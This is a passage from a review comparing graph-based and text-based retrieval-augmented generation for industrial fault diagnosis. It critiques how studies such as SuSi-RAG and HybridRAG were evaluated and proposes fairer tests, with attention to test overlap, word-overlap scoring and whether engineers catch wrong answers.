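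It is less clear that the graph caused the gain. Without re-ranking, SuSi-RAG led text retrieval by only two questions, a difference that Zhang and colleagues treat as indicative only. Re-ranking added the other seven questions to the lead, and two of the three rankings it combines come from methods that compare text. The text system also used re-ranking, but implemented it differently, so a fair test would apply the same re-ranking to both.

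The matching formula also uses little of the graph's structure. Zhang and colleagues motivate their design with causal chains, such as welding scrap traced back through a position offset and a gripper to a failed cylinder. But the formula compares the entries of one event at a time and doesn't follow links between parts. An ordinary table with the same columns might match records just as well. That would still be useful to a factory, because a table is easier to maintain.

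### Other industrial comparisons

*An intelligent guided troubleshooting method for aircraft based on HybirdRAG* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared text retrieval, graph retrieval and a combination of the two on 100 questions about drone faults. All three used the same language model, Qwen2-72B, and drew on 1,000 fault records and 20 MB of technical manuals. The main measure was F1, calculated here from the words an answer shares with the reference answer.

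Word-overlap F1 can give a wrong diagnosis a higher score than a correct one. If the reference is "left brake pressure sensor failed", the wrong answer "right brake pressure sensor failed" shares four of five words and scores 80%. The correct answer "the left brake pressure sensor has failed so replace it" contains all five reference words but scores only 67%, because its five extra words lower the score.

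To measure the hallucination rate, Xie and colleagues also had a language model compare each answer with the reference and rate the answer's invented or incorrect content. They reported separate results for 82 of the 100 questions. For these, the documents lacked the fault cases, causes or solutions but described how the equipment involved works.

| Retrieval method | F1, all 100 | F1, 82 new faults | Hallucination rate, all 100 | Hallucination rate, 82 new faults |
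|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 76.59% | 69.54% | 35.43% | 46.05% |
| Graph | 80.12% | 75.69% | 24.05% | 23.76% |
| Combined | 84.83% | 81.50% | 16.67% | 15.01% |

Across all questions, the graph scored 3.5 F1 points higher than text, close to the small gain in the invented example. The combined system gained 8.2 points, but it also added keyword search, re-ranking and a planner that could search the graph up to five times. Because these additions could also explain the higher score, it does not show that graph facts and text complement each other, although that is plausible.

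The results for new faults would be the most valuable in the study, since a graph of how equipment works should help most when no past case exists. Unfortunately, they conflict with the overall results. Even if text retrieval had scored 100% on the other 18 questions, its average over all 100 would be

0.82 × 69.54 + 0.18 × 100 = 75.02

That is below the reported 76.59. The text system's hallucination rates also conflict, because a 46.05% rate on 82 questions would by itself put the overall rate above 35.43%. The two sets of scores may come from separate runs, but the advantage on new faults remains uncertain until somebody explains the difference.

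Xie and colleagues also found that the combined system was weaker at identifying root causes and judging abnormal signals than its average scores suggest, partly because the model misread relation types. For example, it sometimes treated "cause", which links one fault to another, as a link from a fault to a past case. An average across question types can therefore hide poor performance on the type that matters most for diagnosis.

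*Integrated Multimodal AI System for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning, Object Sensing, and Damage Analysis* (2026) controls for source material more closely, because its graph and text index come from the same passages. The graph version won about twice as many comparisons as the text version, with some ties. A win shows that one answer was better than the other, but not whether either was correct.

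Graph-based systems also outperformed text retrieval in the production-line study by Okazaki and colleagues and the engine-assembly study by Wang and colleagues, though in the first, text retrieval beat a standard graph network on one of three failures. In most of these comparisons, the researchers who developed the graph system also chose the text system to compare it with. If developers spend months on the graph system and a few days on the text system, the gain may have little to do with the graph.

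Clearer examples of text retrieval matching or beating graph retrieval come from outside fault diagnosis. *Towards trustworthy LLMs* (Navarro-Bringas, 2026) compared the two on questions about managing large projects. The precision of the retrieved material was 0.86 for text retrieval and 0.85 for graph retrieval, and the answers were about equally correct. For general questions, *When to use Graphs in RAG* cites a study by Han and colleagues in which graph retrieval was 13.4% less accurate than text retrieval on Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries. The loss was 16.6% when the answer depended on current information. The same paper cites another study in which graph retrieval improved reasoning by 4.5% on questions that require several connected facts, but took 2.3 times as long on average.

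A technician's request for a torque setting is closer to the first group, while a question about why two machines stopped together is closer to the second. A plant could keep both kinds of retrieval and choose between them for each question.

### Test faults that are already in the graph

A high score can also come from a test that only requires the system to find a stored answer. At Bosch, each of the 26 questions came from a maintenance document, and the system had to retrieve that document. This is a fair test for recurring faults, but it does not measure how the system handles a fault that nobody has recorded. For one station, the plant's dashboard showed 72 questions from daily use for which the graph had no relevant past event.

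The wind-turbine result may also reflect overlap between the test logs and the graph. In a dataset description, Men, the lead researcher on To-FD-EKG, writes that a graph of turbine faults came from two years of work orders at a single wind farm. If the test logs came from the same orders, the graph would already contain their causes and remedies, and a high similarity score would mainly show that the system can repeat them.

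Invented numbers show how much overlap can hide. Suppose 90 of 100 test faults are in the graph and the system diagnoses 95% of them, but it diagnoses only 20% of the 10 new ones. Its overall accuracy is

0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 20% = 87.5%

On a new production line where half the faults are unrecorded, the same system would reach 57.5%. Researchers can avoid the problem by building the graph from work orders up to a cutoff date, testing it on later faults, and reporting results for recurring and new faults separately. Splitting the data by date also reflects how a plant would use the system.

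### Invented questions and automatic grading

Researchers often write their own test questions because real ones with confirmed answers are scarce, and their choice of questions can decide the result. In Chethan's aircraft supply-chain test, a graph program answered all 11 original questions correctly and ordinary text retrieval answered none. The questions represented tasks that text retrieval cannot do in one search, such as listing every component that has only one supplier. The graph program had a procedure for each task, so Chethan describes it as an upper bound. The result shows that some questions need a calculation over the whole graph, but the test did not measure how often engineers would ask them.

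A log of real questions would be a better source of test questions. Bosch's assistant had handled 10,664 interactions by April 2026, so researchers could draw a random sample and have engineers establish the correct answers.

Grading adds more uncertainty. Chethan graded the answers and then had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, grade them too. Their agreement was 0.716 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is good agreement, but the graders can still disagree about enough answers to erase a lead of a few points. In diagnosis, graders also need to be asked specifically whether an answer names the confirmed cause. If they are asked only whether it is good, they may give credit for clear writing and sensible safety advice. An engineer could then check a sample of the automatic grades.

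Software can grade a diagnosis test exactly when the answers are fault codes. *An Evaluation Framework for Fault Diagnosis Using Technical Manuals in Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, by Lukens, Bishof and colleagues, presents such a test for ground vehicles, in which a system recommends fault codes from technical manuals. Researchers could build a graph from the same manuals and test a system that uses it on the same tasks. This would compare the graph with plain text, with little dispute about the grading.

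### Whether engineers catch a wrong diagnosis

A wrong diagnosis does less damage if the engineer notices the mistake. Links to stored records should make mistakes easier to notice, but they could also do harm if an attached record makes a wrong answer look more reliable.

The most relevant figures come from SuSi-RAG's first eight months on a Bosch production line, where its answers included links to their sources. Users flagged 529 of the 10,664 answers, and maintenance experts confirmed that 400 of the flagged answers, about three quarters, were wrong.

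The 400 confirmed errors amount to 3.75% of all answers, but nobody checked the answers that users hadn't flagged. Zhang and colleagues therefore call 96.25% an upper bound on accuracy. The share of errors that users caught depends on the total number of errors, which is unknown. Users caught 75% of the errors if 5% of all answers were wrong, but only 19% if 20% were wrong.

The controlled test gives some reason to expect a total error rate above 3.75%. The expert in that test withheld 16% of the available marks, although an answer can lose marks for being incomplete rather than wrong. Experts could settle much of the question by checking a random sample of unflagged answers. If they found no errors in 300, the error rate among all unflagged answers would probably be below 1%.

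In Navarro-Bringas's project-management study, experts rated graph-based answers higher for accuracy, completeness and trustworthiness than answers from the other method, although measured correctness was about the same. The ratings alone can't establish whether the experts noticed real improvements that the measure missed or trusted the graph-based answers too much.

An experiment with known faults could test whether seeing the supporting graph records helps engineers reject wrong diagnoses. Researchers would give engineers a mixture of right and wrong diagnoses, show half of the engineers the records, and count how many wrong diagnoses each group accepted. Some of the wrong diagnoses should be supported by a real record in which the same symptom had a different cause, because an engineer who only checks that the record exists will not catch those.
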